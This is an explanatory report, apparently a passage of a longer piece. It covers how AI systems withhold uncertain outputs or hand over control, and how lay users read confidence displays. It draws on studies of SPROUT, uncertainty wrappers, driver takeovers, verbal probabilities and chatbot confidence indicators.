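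Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, analyse the gap between a real system and one that ranks its errors last. They trace it to five sources: inherently unpredictable cases, a model too simple for the task, a poor ranking of cases, too little data, and practical problems such as distribution shift. More labelled cases help when there is too little data, but they don't make inherently unpredictable cases easier to predict.

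Recalibration does little to close the gap. A correction such as temperature scaling changes the confidence values but keeps the cases in the same order, or nearly the same order when there are more than two possible answers. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows that if the order stays the same, the system delivers the same answers at any given answer rate. To improve the curve, a developer needs new information about each case. Recalibration is still needed to put a threshold based on costs in the right place. System C in the first section had the same curve as System B, but it showed "90%" on answers that were wrong four times in five, so a threshold of 85% would have let them all through.

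### Blocking suspect outputs with SPROUT

Zoppi and colleagues built SPROUT, a program that adds such information from outside the model. It checks each output of a classifier and blocks the ones it suspects are wrong. SPROUT calculates nine uncertainty measures:

- Two use the classifier's output probabilities: the highest probability, and how evenly the probabilities spread over the answers.
- Three examine the input. One counts features outside their usual range, one makes a simple statistical estimate of the answer, and one tests how well a network trained on familiar inputs can compress and rebuild this one.
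- Three look for agreement among other classifiers: one checking classifier, a group of them, and several that each learned from part of the training data.
- One tests whether the classifier gives the same answer to similar inputs.

A second model, a random forest of 30 decision trees, combines the measures into a decision to deliver or withhold an answer. Zoppi and colleagues trained it on more than 13 million examples from eight classifiers and 29 datasets, then tested it on four other datasets.

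A program that withholds a classifier's outputs also makes mistakes, so evaluating it requires counting how many right and wrong outputs it shows and how many of each it withholds. Suppose a classifier is right in 90 of 100 cases, and the program withholds 5 of the right outputs and 8 of the wrong ones. Users then see 85 right outputs and 2 wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
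| Delivered | 85 | 2 | 87 |
| Withheld | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The user gets an answer in 87% of cases, and 2.3% of those answers are wrong (2 of 87). With the costs used above, the average cost per case falls from 10 to 2.65. A developer who reported only the 2.3% error rate would hide the fact that 13 people got no answer, 5 of whom could have had a correct one.

SPROUT's best result was with a logistic regression model that had been wrong on 22.6% of cases in SDN20, a dataset of network attacks. SPROUT withheld 22.6% of the model's outputs, nearly all of them errors, and no wrong outputs remained. It did less well with a decision tree on UNSW, another dataset of attacks. Errors fell from about 15% to about 7% of all cases, but right answers also fell, from 85.2% to 80.2%, and only 60% of the withheld outputs were errors. About 8% of the delivered outputs were still wrong.

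The result was probably perfect partly because SPROUT was checking logistic regression, a simple method, and one of its checkers was XGBoost, a much stronger one. A developer with XGBoost could use it for the task itself. Agreement among other classifiers accounted for 87% of the weight in SPROUT's decisions, and the checked model's own probabilities accounted for only 6%. This fits Rabanser and Papernot's conclusion that better abstention requires a new ranking of cases.

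SPROUT works with any classifier whose output probabilities are available, but some of its measures are slow, which could rule it out for a car that must react at once. Zoppi and colleagues did not test it on networks designed for images or on models that predict quantities.

### Uncertainty wrappers

Michael Kläs and colleagues at the Fraunhofer institute IESE in Germany developed the uncertainty wrapper, which also treats the model as a closed box but gives a reason for each estimate and an upper limit on the error rate. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes how the wrapper works for a system that detects pedestrians in camera images.

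1. The developer lists factors that affect the quality of the input, such as rain, a dirty lens or the distance to the pedestrian, and finds a way to measure each one.
2. A decision tree uses these factors to sort cases into groups, called leaves, within which the model's error rate is similar. One leaf might contain dry scenes with a pedestrian less than 15 metres away.
3. Calibration data show how often the model is wrong in each leaf. The wrapper doesn't use this rate directly. It calculates an upper limit that the true rate should stay below at a chosen confidence level, such as 99%.
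4. A separate check estimates whether the case lies in the operating scope, the conditions in which developers designed and tested the system to work. It might compare the car's GPS position with the approved area.

The upper limit makes the wrapper more cautious where it has fewer calibration cases. If the model made 10 errors in 1,000 calibration cases, the 99% upper limit on its error rate is about 2.0%. With 1 error in 100 cases, the observed rate is the same, but the limit is about 6.5%. Even a leaf with no errors in 50 cases has a limit of 8.8%, so under the cost rule above, the system should withhold every output in that leaf.

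Because the boundaries between leaves are sharp, pedestrians at 14.9 and 15.1 metres may fall into different leaves and get very different estimates. Gerber and colleagues tested five smoother alternatives in simulated traffic. Averaging many trees was the most promising, but it made the estimates slower to compute and harder to explain.

The scope check matters because the limit for a leaf holds only for conditions like those in the calibration data. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that no guarantee can hold under every distribution shift unless the developer assumes something about the shift or lets the system decline to act in some cases. The scope check identifies some of the cases in which the system can decline.

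*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to flow cytometry, a blood test that identifies cells by how they scatter laser light and glow. Small neural networks identified four types of cell, and a wrapper estimated the uncertainty for each one. The researchers divided samples from 100 healthy donors, each with about 65,000 measured cells, into 33 for training, 33 for calibration and 34 for testing. They used a confidence level of 99%.

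The wrapper combines the uncertainty about each cell into a range for the whole sample. Suppose a network labels 1,000 cells as lymphocytes (a type of white blood cell), each with at least 98% certainty, and 9,000 others as not lymphocytes, each with at most 0.5% uncertainty. The lower end of the range for the lymphocyte count is 1,000 × 0.98 = 980, and the upper end is 1,000 + 9,000 × 0.005 = 1,045. A wide range is a sign that the laboratory should look at the sample again.

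The best wrapper for lymphocytes lowered the Brier score from 0.00311 to 0.00255, and the best one for natural killer cells lowered it from 0.00511 to 0.00429. Ranges tended to be wider when the networks' counts were further from the true counts. In sample 28, the uncertainty showed that two kinds of cell overlapped, so the remedy was a new sample or different markers. In sample 26, it led to the discovery of an error in the human labels.

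In sample 18, however, the network was wrong and the range was too narrow to include the true value. Jöckel and colleagues suspect that the calibration data were partly to blame. Cells from one donor resemble each other, so two million cells from 33 people provide much less evidence than two million independent cases, and the 99% limits are less conservative than they look. The study had no scope check because every sample came from the intended population of healthy donors, but a wrapper for sick patients would need one. The specialists who used these ranges could examine the cells themselves, which a patient can't do.

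| Method | Labelled data | Access | Cost | Guarantee | Shift | Groups | Output for lay users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on confidence | Some, to recalibrate and to draw the curve | A confidence score | Almost none | None | Confident errors pass | May withhold more from some groups | An answer or a referral |
| SPROUT | Training cases to set up the measures | Output probabilities and repeated queries | Several extra models, some slow | None | Includes novelty measures, but no direct test | Unclear | An answer or none |
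| Uncertainty wrapper | Hundreds of independent cases per leaf | Outputs, plus measures of input quality | Low in use, but experts must choose the factors | Upper limit on the error rate in each leaf, if calibration cases are independent and representative | Separate scope check, where developers build one | Can treat groups separately if the tree includes them | A limit on the chance of error, or a handover |

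### Handing control to a driver

The cost rule above assumes that a handover always works. If one handover in ten fails and a failure costs 100, the expected cost of a handover is 5 + 10 = 15, and the confidence threshold for continuing falls from 95% to 85%. At 90% confidence, continuing costs 10 and handing over costs 15. Neither is acceptable if there is a safer choice, such as slowing down or stopping at the side of the road.

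When a self-driving car reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, the driver may be watching a video as the car signals them to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on what happens after such a signal. They cite an analysis of 520 cases, in which drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to make their first deliberate steering or braking movement. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within studies, a minority of drivers usually takes much longer than the rest, so a warning timed for the average driver gives them too little time.

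Many experiments give drivers seven seconds to take over, in which a car at 120 km/h travels about 233 metres. Liang and colleagues cite two studies that suggest this may be too short. They also subtracted drivers' takeover times from the warning times that researchers recommended, and found that drivers first reacted in 2.65 seconds but needed about six seconds more, so a quick reaction is weak evidence of a safe takeover.

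*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) focuses on the first seconds after drivers take control, when the risk is elevated. Its 41 participants drove a full-size simulator, but their average age was 23. Evidence on older drivers is mixed. One study that Liang and colleagues cite found that older drivers took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61, while another found no significant difference.

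Continuous information about uncertainty can prepare a driver before the car asks them to take over. In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues tested this with 34 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes while the participants searched for shapes on a tablet. For half of them, the dashboard showed a beating heart whose rate rose from 50 to 140 beats a minute as fog thickened. Near the end, in thick fog, the car asked the driver to take over when it was seven seconds from hitting a stopped vehicle.

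| Measure | With display | Without display |
|---|---|---|
| Closest approach to a collision (time remaining) | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Time to first reaction | 2.09 s | 2.36 s (difference not significant) |

Drivers with the display did not come as close to crashing and swerved less sharply, although they did not react significantly faster. When the researchers paused the simulation earlier in the drive, these drivers also answered more questions about the surrounding traffic correctly. The benefit therefore seems to come from what drivers knew before the request. Trust in the car fell as the fog thickened among drivers with the display, but did not change in the other group.

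The display also had drawbacks. Participants reported more effort, spent 12% of their time looking at it before the takeover, and completed fewer tablet tasks even in clear weather. The displayed heart rate followed the simulated visibility exactly, so the experiment tested only an accurate display. A real car's estimate could be wrong, and a calm heartbeat in dangerous conditions might make drivers less careful.

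A signal that drivers can feel doesn't compete for their visual attention. In *Feeling Uncertain*, Driessen (2019) tested a belt that vibrates on the side from which another vehicle is approaching. When the system didn't know which lane the vehicle was in, the vibration swept back and forth across the possible directions. Drivers did better with this vague signal than with a belt that didn't vibrate when confidence was below a set level. Withholding an uncertain answer can therefore discard useful information that users could combine with another source, such as their view of the road.

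### Too many requests

Handing over control whenever confidence falls below a threshold produces many false alarms, even if the system is calibrated. If a calibrated car hands over below 95% confidence, then of 100 handovers at 94% confidence, about 94 would be unnecessary. The rule is still correct, because the other six could be crashes, but the driver mostly experiences interruptions for no visible reason. This can lead to alarm fatigue, in which people respond less and less to warnings. Kunze and colleagues call this the cry-wolf effect. Liang and colleagues add that drivers may think a request that comes too early is a false alarm, which is dangerous if they then ignore it.

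Alarm fatigue makes later handovers riskier. Suppose repeated false alarms lead a driver to ignore one takeover request in five. If the car then has a 50% chance of making an error that causes 100 units of harm, the ignored requests add an expected harm of 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 units per request. Very rare alarms are also a problem, because people stop monitoring a system that almost never fails. Warnings that escalate in steps may help with both problems, since they can keep drivers informed without requiring them to take over each time.

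Experts who are sent uncertain cases may receive more requests than they can handle. In December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests formed a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be operational management rather than the cars' software. A commentary from Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis blocked others, so helpers who treat each car separately may struggle to clear them.

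A small rise in requests can cause a long delay once staff have no spare capacity. If remote staff can clear ten requests a minute, eight a minute cause little delay, but 30 a minute add 20 to the queue every minute. After ten minutes, a new request has to wait 20 minutes. Developers therefore need to test handovers when many systems are uncertain at once, not only one. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This is an improvement if the information makes the cars' decisions more reliable, but only lowering the confidence they need to proceed without help would reduce delays by allowing more errors.

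### Confident errors

A confidence threshold works only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. In the easier condition of Sánchez's audit, a threshold of 90% would have withheld none of GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers, because every answer had at least that confidence.

A more serious example is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. It relies entirely on cameras, and its software is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired them and warn the driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect the impaired visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Full Self-Driving also lost track of the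 vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla concluded that an update to the warning software might have affected three of the nine crashes. The regulator escalated its investigation in March 2026, and it now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. A driver who trusted the absence of a warning would have had almost none of the seven seconds that simulator studies allow.

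A check is more likely to catch confident errors if it uses information the model lacks. This might be a radar reading or weather report for a car, or a database of maximum doses for a chatbot.

The cost rule still applies where no such check exists. If confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, the decision depends only on the overall error rate. With the costs used above, a health service should send all dose questions to a pharmacist if its chatbot gets more than one in twenty wrong, whatever confidence the chatbot states.

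## How lay users interpret words, numbers and displays of uncertainty

A system that gives an answer still has to express its confidence in a form the user can understand. If a chatbot's advice about a missed tablet has a 90% chance of being right, the developer could show that probability in several ways.

| Format | Example | What it conveys | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "90% confident" | An exact figure | What the 90% is a share of |
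| Natural frequency | "Of 100 answers like this, about 90 are right" | The group behind the figure, and the ten failures | Brevity, and "like this" needs explaining |
| Verbal phrase | "This is very likely right" | The gist, in everyday language | The size of the chance |
| Label | "High confidence" | A quick way to sort answers | The cutoff, and whether 90% is enough for a dose |
| Range | "Between 85% and 94% of such answers are right" | How much evidence supports the estimate | A single figure to act on |
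| Icon array | 100 small figures, 90 of them shaded | The part and the whole at a glance | Very small chances, which need thousands of figures |
| Highlighted text | The time limit marked as doubtful | Where the doubt lies | How large the doubt is, and any error the system did not mark |

### How widely people differ on "likely"

Doctors often describe risks in words because they expect patients to struggle with numbers. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how lay people interpret such words and whether they prefer them. In 24 of the studies, participants assigned a number to each phrase.

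| Phrase | Average | Range of study averages | Range of individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 7–21% | 0–80% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 13–27% | 0–85% |
| Possible | 43% | 37–62% | Not reported |
| Common | 59% | 34–71% | 10–100% |
| Likely | 72% | 66–94% | Not reported |
| Very likely | 84% | 75–93% | 20–100% |

The last column exaggerates how much typical readers differ, because the individual answers come from only four studies and one careless participant can set an extreme. The study averages are better evidence that readers differ. "Likely" meant 66% on average to one group of participants and 94% to another. If a chatbot calls its answer "likely" to be right, the first group would expect about one such answer in three to be wrong, and the second about one in seventeen.

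Readers often misinterpret words for probability even when those words have official definitions. European Commission guidelines for drug leaflets reserve "rare" for side effects that occur in 0.01% to 0.1% of patients, and "common" for 1% to 10%. If 100,000 people take a drug, a "rare" side effect should affect between 10 and 100, but the average reader would expect 10,000. In two large studies, about 70% of participants gave a figure outside the official range. A chatbot company that defines "likely" on a help page should expect similar results.

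Some of the variation may come from how researchers ask the question. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a 2025 study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, had people state in different formats what "likely" meant. Among users who answered with a frequency, 54% put "likely" at 50% or less, compared with 18% of those who gave a percentage chance and 16% of those who rated their certainty.

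A majority of patients preferred numbers, either alone or with words, in 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues found on this question. People may not understand the format they prefer, but an app can easily provide both words and numbers, as in "very likely (about 85 in 100)". The words give the gist, and the number limits how far readers can misinterpret them.

### When a language model writes "very likely"

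A chatbot that chooses its own phrases to express uncertainty adds another source of error, because it may not use them as people do. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared how people and language models use these phrases. They collected the numbers people attach to 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. Then they gave language models a list of phrases to use in their answers and checked how often the answers were right.

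Their method, VOCAL, fits a value c_i between 0 and 1 to each phrase. If an answer contains several phrases, its predicted chance of being right is the average of their values. The method picks the values that minimise the log-loss on answers already marked right or wrong, plus a penalty:

γ Σ W_ij (c_i − c_j)²

Here W_ij is the similarity between phrases i and j, and γ sets how strong the penalty is. The penalty pulls similar phrases towards the same value, which helps with phrases that a model rarely uses. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o, an old model, on science questions.

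| Phrase | Value for GPT-4o | Value for people |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Sure | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| I think | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Almost certain | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Very likely | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Likely | 0.00 | 0.66 |

At face value, answers that GPT-4o called "very likely" were right about a third of the time, when a reader would expect 85%. But the exact figures are doubtful. The published accuracy for "likely" answers is zero, which is hard to believe and could come from a handful of cases. All the published GPT-4o values are also multiples of 1/31, which is more typical of positions in a ranking than of fitted probabilities. The order of the phrases is therefore more credible than the sizes of the gaps between them, although even the order is strange, since "I think" ranks above "almost certain".

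In the same paper, Duan and colleagues scored GPT-4o's phrases on school maths problems using the values people assign to those phrases. The AUC was 0.41, which is worse than chance. Using values fitted to the model raised the AUC to about 0.6. People's values did better than chance in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, so the mismatch depends on the task. A developer can test for it by collecting a few hundred marked answers and counting how often each phrase accompanies a correct answer. It may be simpler to have the program choose the phrase from a recalibrated confidence score.

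### What readers infer from an explanation

Many chatbot replies contain no statement of confidence, so readers have to judge them from the explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well readers do this. The 301 participants, all in the United States, each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and stated how likely each answer was to be right. Of the three models used, all now old, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

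The models' confidence, which the participants did not see, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. The 122 people who read the models' default explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than chance, so the explanations lacked useful information that was present in the models' confidence.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions may explain part of this. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that covered the range of model confidence fairly evenly, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and participants had no way of knowing that the questions were unusually hard for the models. The selection does not explain the low AUC, which depends on how people rank the answers, not on how high their estimates are overall.

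Another 179 participants saw explanations that varied in length and in stated confidence. The shortest only stated confidence, in about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", and the longest typically had between 64 and 115 words. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUC was 0.54 for the longest explanations and 0.57 for the shortest, and the analysis favoured no real difference. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at spotting the model's errors in it.

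As intended, people gave the lowest estimates after "I am not sure", higher ones after "I am somewhat sure", and the highest after "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a chatbot that matches its wording to its confidence. Each question had appeared with all three levels of wording, whatever the model's confidence, so the researchers kept only the responses in which the wording fit, for example "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. In this subset, people's calibration and discrimination were better than with default explanations, though still generally worse than the model's own.

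Nobody in the study used a chatbot that consistently matched its wording to its confidence. Users of such a chatbot might learn to rely on the phrases more, or stop noticing "I am not sure" after seeing it on every third answer. Participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because recognising that an answer is doubtful does not tell someone which answer is right.

### Competing meanings of "85% confident"

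A percentage is more precise than a phrase, but readers still have to work out what it measures. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed designs for a chatbot's confidence display to eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. Some took the percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One interviewee took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

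Each meaning calls for a different response. Suppose a reply about a missed tablet makes ten claims and has "85% confident" beneath it. If 85% is the chance that the whole reply is right, it probably contains no errors. If it is the share of claims that are right, one or two of the ten are wrong, and the patient should look for them. If it is a sign that the system has checked its work, the patient seems to have nothing left to look for. Eight young people are too few to show how common each reading is, but enough to show that the number needs an explanation.

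Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because percentages seemed more exact. One wanted to see 100% for a question about a drug. A label doesn't show whether the system's confidence is high enough for a particular question. In the experiment that followed, "high confidence" corresponded to 85%, but with the costs used in the previous section, a chatbot should withhold dose advice when its confidence is below 95%.

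The researchers also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used chatbots at least monthly. Knowing when a chatbot was not confident was rated as important by 79% for health advice and by 42% for games and role-play. Yet asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways of checking an answer.

In the experiment, 5,151 American adults each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. The wrong dose was dangerous, starting at 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. The screenshot had either no indicator or one of five kinds: a label, a more prominent label in a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

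Participants rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence indicator at 3.77 on a five-point scale and those with a low-confidence indicator at 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Both ratings were above the midpoint. This comparison does not show the effect of adding an indicator to a screen that had none.

Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, almost exactly the same gap as the indicator produced. The indicator therefore influenced people about as much as the truth did, even though the researchers had assigned it without regard to whether the answers were right. Users have so little else to judge by that a badly calibrated indicator could mislead them as easily as a well-calibrated one could help them.

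The form of the indicator made little difference. People trusted answers with labels slightly more than answers with percentages, which is an advantage only if the answers are trustworthy. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators had weaker effects on medical questions, but they found no significant interaction with topic in their analysis of perceived accuracy. People rated the medical answers lower overall.

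Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the kind of indicator no longer affected their trust. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust fell by an average of 1.42 points if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 if it was right. Trust fell especially sharply when a wrong answer had been shown with high confidence, and the researchers suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable. But if a system deliberately understates its confidence, the number it shows is false and people may reject good advice. Most patients never find out so quickly whether an answer was right, so they may act only on their first impression.

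The small effects may be partly due to the study's design. Participants saw a single static screenshot and had nothing to decide, so they had little reason to study the indicator and no chance to learn how reliable it was. Three of the six authors list Meta as their affiliation, and a fourth, now at OpenAI, did the work while at Meta. Both companies run chatbots of the kind the study examines.

### Saying what the number counts

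Health communicators have dealt with the same ambiguity for decades. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a 2013 guide for people who write decision aids for patients, advises against the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it is unclear whose chance it is. The guide's preferred wording is "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes", which specifies the group and the period.

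The guide also accepts "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes". *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a 2026 article on bone fractures, is stricter and describes natural frequencies ("X out of 100 people like you") as consistently easier to understand than percentages. This may be partly because a writer using a frequency has to name the group, which a percentage can leave out. For a chatbot, the equivalent is "Of 100 answers to questions about missed tablets, about 85 are right". A developer can write that only after checking a sample of such answers.

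Frequencies are particularly helpful when a reader has to combine several figures. Suppose 1% of the people who photograph a mole have melanoma, and a skin app warns 90% of those with melanoma and 10% of those without it. In frequencies, 10 of every 1,000 users have melanoma, and 9 of them get a warning. Of the other 990, 99 also get one. That makes 108 warnings, of which 9, or about 8%, are correct. Many people who saw only the percentages would guess that a warning means a high chance of cancer.

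Many people get Bayesian inference problems wrong even when the information is given as natural frequencies. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a 2025 trial with 329 medical and psychology students, 36% found the right answer using natural frequencies, compared with 22% using odds and likelihood ratios. If nearly two thirds of university students fail, an app that warns of melanoma should not leave the calculation to its users. It can state that of 100 people who get this warning, about 8 have melanoma.

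The choice of denominator also affects how large a risk seems. In *From numerical to empathy*, a 2025 experiment on doctor-patient communication, people judged a small chance to be about 24 points higher when it appeared as "1 in X" than as "X in 100". The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of about 19 points either way. The effect reversed for large chances. An app that shows several risks should use the same denominator for all of them. Otherwise, a user who sees "1 in 20" and "1 in 50" has to work out that the larger number means the smaller risk.

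### Icons, and what happens without a number

An icon array shows the same information as a natural frequency, usually with 100 small figures, some of them coloured. *Animated Graphics for Comparing Two Risks* (2012) summarises earlier comparisons in which icon arrays had clear advantages over bar graphs and pie charts. Icon arrays seem to help because they show the affected people as part of the whole group.

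*Too Worried to Judge*, a 2018 experiment, compared icons against written frequencies for breast cancer and high blood pressure. Readers found the icons easier, and for breast cancer they rated the difficulty of the icons at 3.0 and of the written frequencies at 4.1. Ratings of ease do not prove understanding, but the people who saw icons were also more sensitive to differences between the probabilities. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* (2024), a commentary on a large review of health communication, found no proven benefit from adding interaction or animation.

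People still estimate a risk when they aren't told its probability. *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* (2024) tested ways of describing breast cancer treatments. For hormone treatment, women who saw no probabilities rated the risk at 7.3 on average, and women who saw them as a picture rated it at 6.4. The picture evidently corrected beliefs about the risk, but the two groups' hypothetical treatment choices did not differ significantly.

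### Marking the doubtful part of a long answer

A single score for a long reply does not show which claim is doubtful. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees suggested bolding the parts that need checking. Research on highlighting is mixed. In one study Warren and colleagues cite, highlighting made answers easier to check and increased trust. In another, highlighting the uncertain parts made people rely less on wrong answers but reject more correct ones.

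In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that goes further than highlighting. They first watched 12 people read long answers from a language model and mark whatever seemed uncertain. Some doubts were about a date or a whole paragraph, and others were about how two statements fitted together. One reader noticed that an answer gave both 1054 and 1968 as the date an object was first observed. Readers were suspicious of very specific details as well as vague ones.

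U-Lens marks doubtful passages in the text and lists them with the most doubtful first. Clicking a passage opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests a next step, such as searching the web or asking the model to clarify. For single words, sentences and paragraphs, the ranking comes from a statistical model that estimates whether each part is factually supported, using signals such as token probabilities. The researchers fitted it to 7,059 labelled parts of 150 answers. A company that receives only text from another firm's chatbot would need a different source for these scores.

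Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 each tried U-Lens and a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both displays used the same statistical model. In each trial, participants could check five statements before passing the answer on to an imaginary teammate.

| Measure | U-Lens | Sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on statements without errors (of five) | 0.13 | 1.75 |
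| Time for the whole task | 22 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Correct judgements about the checked statements | 72.5% | 62.5% (difference not significant) |

The tool clearly helped people decide where to look, but the evidence that they reached better conclusions is weak. A reader who knows only that a sentence has low support still doesn't know what might be wrong with it. The card could point to a specific problem to check, such as whether the answer had confused two locations. Eight of the 18 people thought the explanations contained too much, and one cared mainly about why the system was uncertain.

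Marking some passages also implies that the rest are safe. One participant said they would never check a sentence that U-Lens had not marked, and others worried about missing errors in the unmarked text. The researchers had excluded answers that were nearly flawless or mostly wrong. In a service that makes few mistakes, more of the marked passages would be correct, and users might lose interest in checking them.

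### Risk tools for patients

Risk calculators pose a further difficulty for patients because their output is itself a probability. A 35% chance of having a baby after fertility treatment is the prediction, not the system's confidence in it. The prediction can also be uncertain, but a second percentage to express that uncertainty would confuse many readers.

Sivaprasad and Reiter (2024), in *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models*, examined feedback on OPIS, a public tool that predicts the outcome of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and follows much of the advice above. One couple's result was a 35.04% chance of having a baby after one cycle, with a graph for further cycles and an explanation that about 35 of 100 couples would have a baby. Even so, 24% of the 37 patients who gave feedback did not understand their results. The decimals probably do not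 help, since they suggest a precision that no such forecast has.

The patients most often asked whether the result still applied to them, given a characteristic that was not among the tool's inputs. The question is sensible because the tool relies on British data from 1999 to 2008 and omits body mass index and smoking, which both affect fertility. Stating the result as a number of couples out of 100 does not show patients whether those couples are like them.

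Sivaprasad and Reiter use a model of heart disease to show why overall accuracy does not show how certain an individual risk estimate is. The model, a decision tree that sorts people into groups, was right for 92% of test cases. One of its low-risk groups contained 1,519 people and another only 19. Suppose that about 11% of each group later developed heart disease (160 people in the large group and 2 in the small one). A 95% range for the true risk would be about 9% to 12% in the large group and 1% to 33% in the small one. Patients in both groups would see "11%" and "92% accurate", although the estimate is far less certain for the small group.

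A range shows the difference, but a patient may read "1% to 33%" as a description of their own body instead of the limits of the data. The tool should explain in words why the range is so wide: "We have records of only 19 people like you, so this figure could be far off." Sivaprasad and Reiter also propose expressing confidence in words, but had not yet tested their ideas on patients. They derive their confidence measure from a p-value, which is not the chance that a prediction is right.

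It is harder to explain that a tool has no relevant data. Lammers, Ferrari and colleagues, in *Theories of Uncertainty Communication*, reviewed 413 experiments and found few on deep uncertainty. They attribute the gap to theories based on probability, which suit only milder forms of uncertainty. Developers therefore have little evidence on how to word a message such as "This tool was not tested on people with your condition." Plain words are a reasonable choice here, because there is no data to support a percentage.

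### Wording a display

These findings support three pieces of advice: state what the number refers to, point out the part that is uncertain, and tell the user what to do next. Consider a chatbot that tells a patient to take a missed tablet if fewer than 12 hours have passed, with "96% confident" underneath. A better display might read:

"Pharmacists checked 200 of our answers about missed tablets, and 192 were right. The 12-hour limit, which differs between drugs, is the part most likely to be wrong. Check the limit in your leaflet or call a pharmacist before you take the tablet."

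The number now refers to an actual count, so it is harder to mistake for a share of the answer or for proof that someone has checked this answer. The patient also knows which detail to look up and where. The company must count only answers to which the chatbot assigned similar confidence, or the figure will be wrong for this answer.

A different study supports each part of this message, and none tested all three together. The message is also about twenty times as long as the label it replaces, and some U-Lens users skipped text when there was too much of it. An app could show the instruction first and the count only when the user taps for it.

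A developer can test the wording cheaply before release by showing the message to a few dozen people from the intended audience and asking, "If 100 patients got an answer like this, how many would get a wrong one?" The correct answer is about four. If many people answer "none", they have taken the number as a guarantee, and the wording needs to change.

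## Whether shown uncertainty changes lay users' decisions

A patient can understand that about 90 in 100 of a chatbot's answers are right and still not know whether to follow its advice about a tablet. Experiments on whether showing uncertainty changes people's decisions have had mixed results, partly because they measure different things.

### Trust, agreement, reliance and accuracy

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) defines trust as an attitude towards a system and reliance as a choice about how to act. Researchers usually measure trust with rating scales, and many measure reliance by agreement, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the system's. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, point out that agreement measures reliance only indirectly, because people might have reached the same answer alone.

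Agreement also doesn't show whether people follow the right answers. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right.

| User | Agreement | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% |
| Rejects 20 answers at random | 80% | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 68% |
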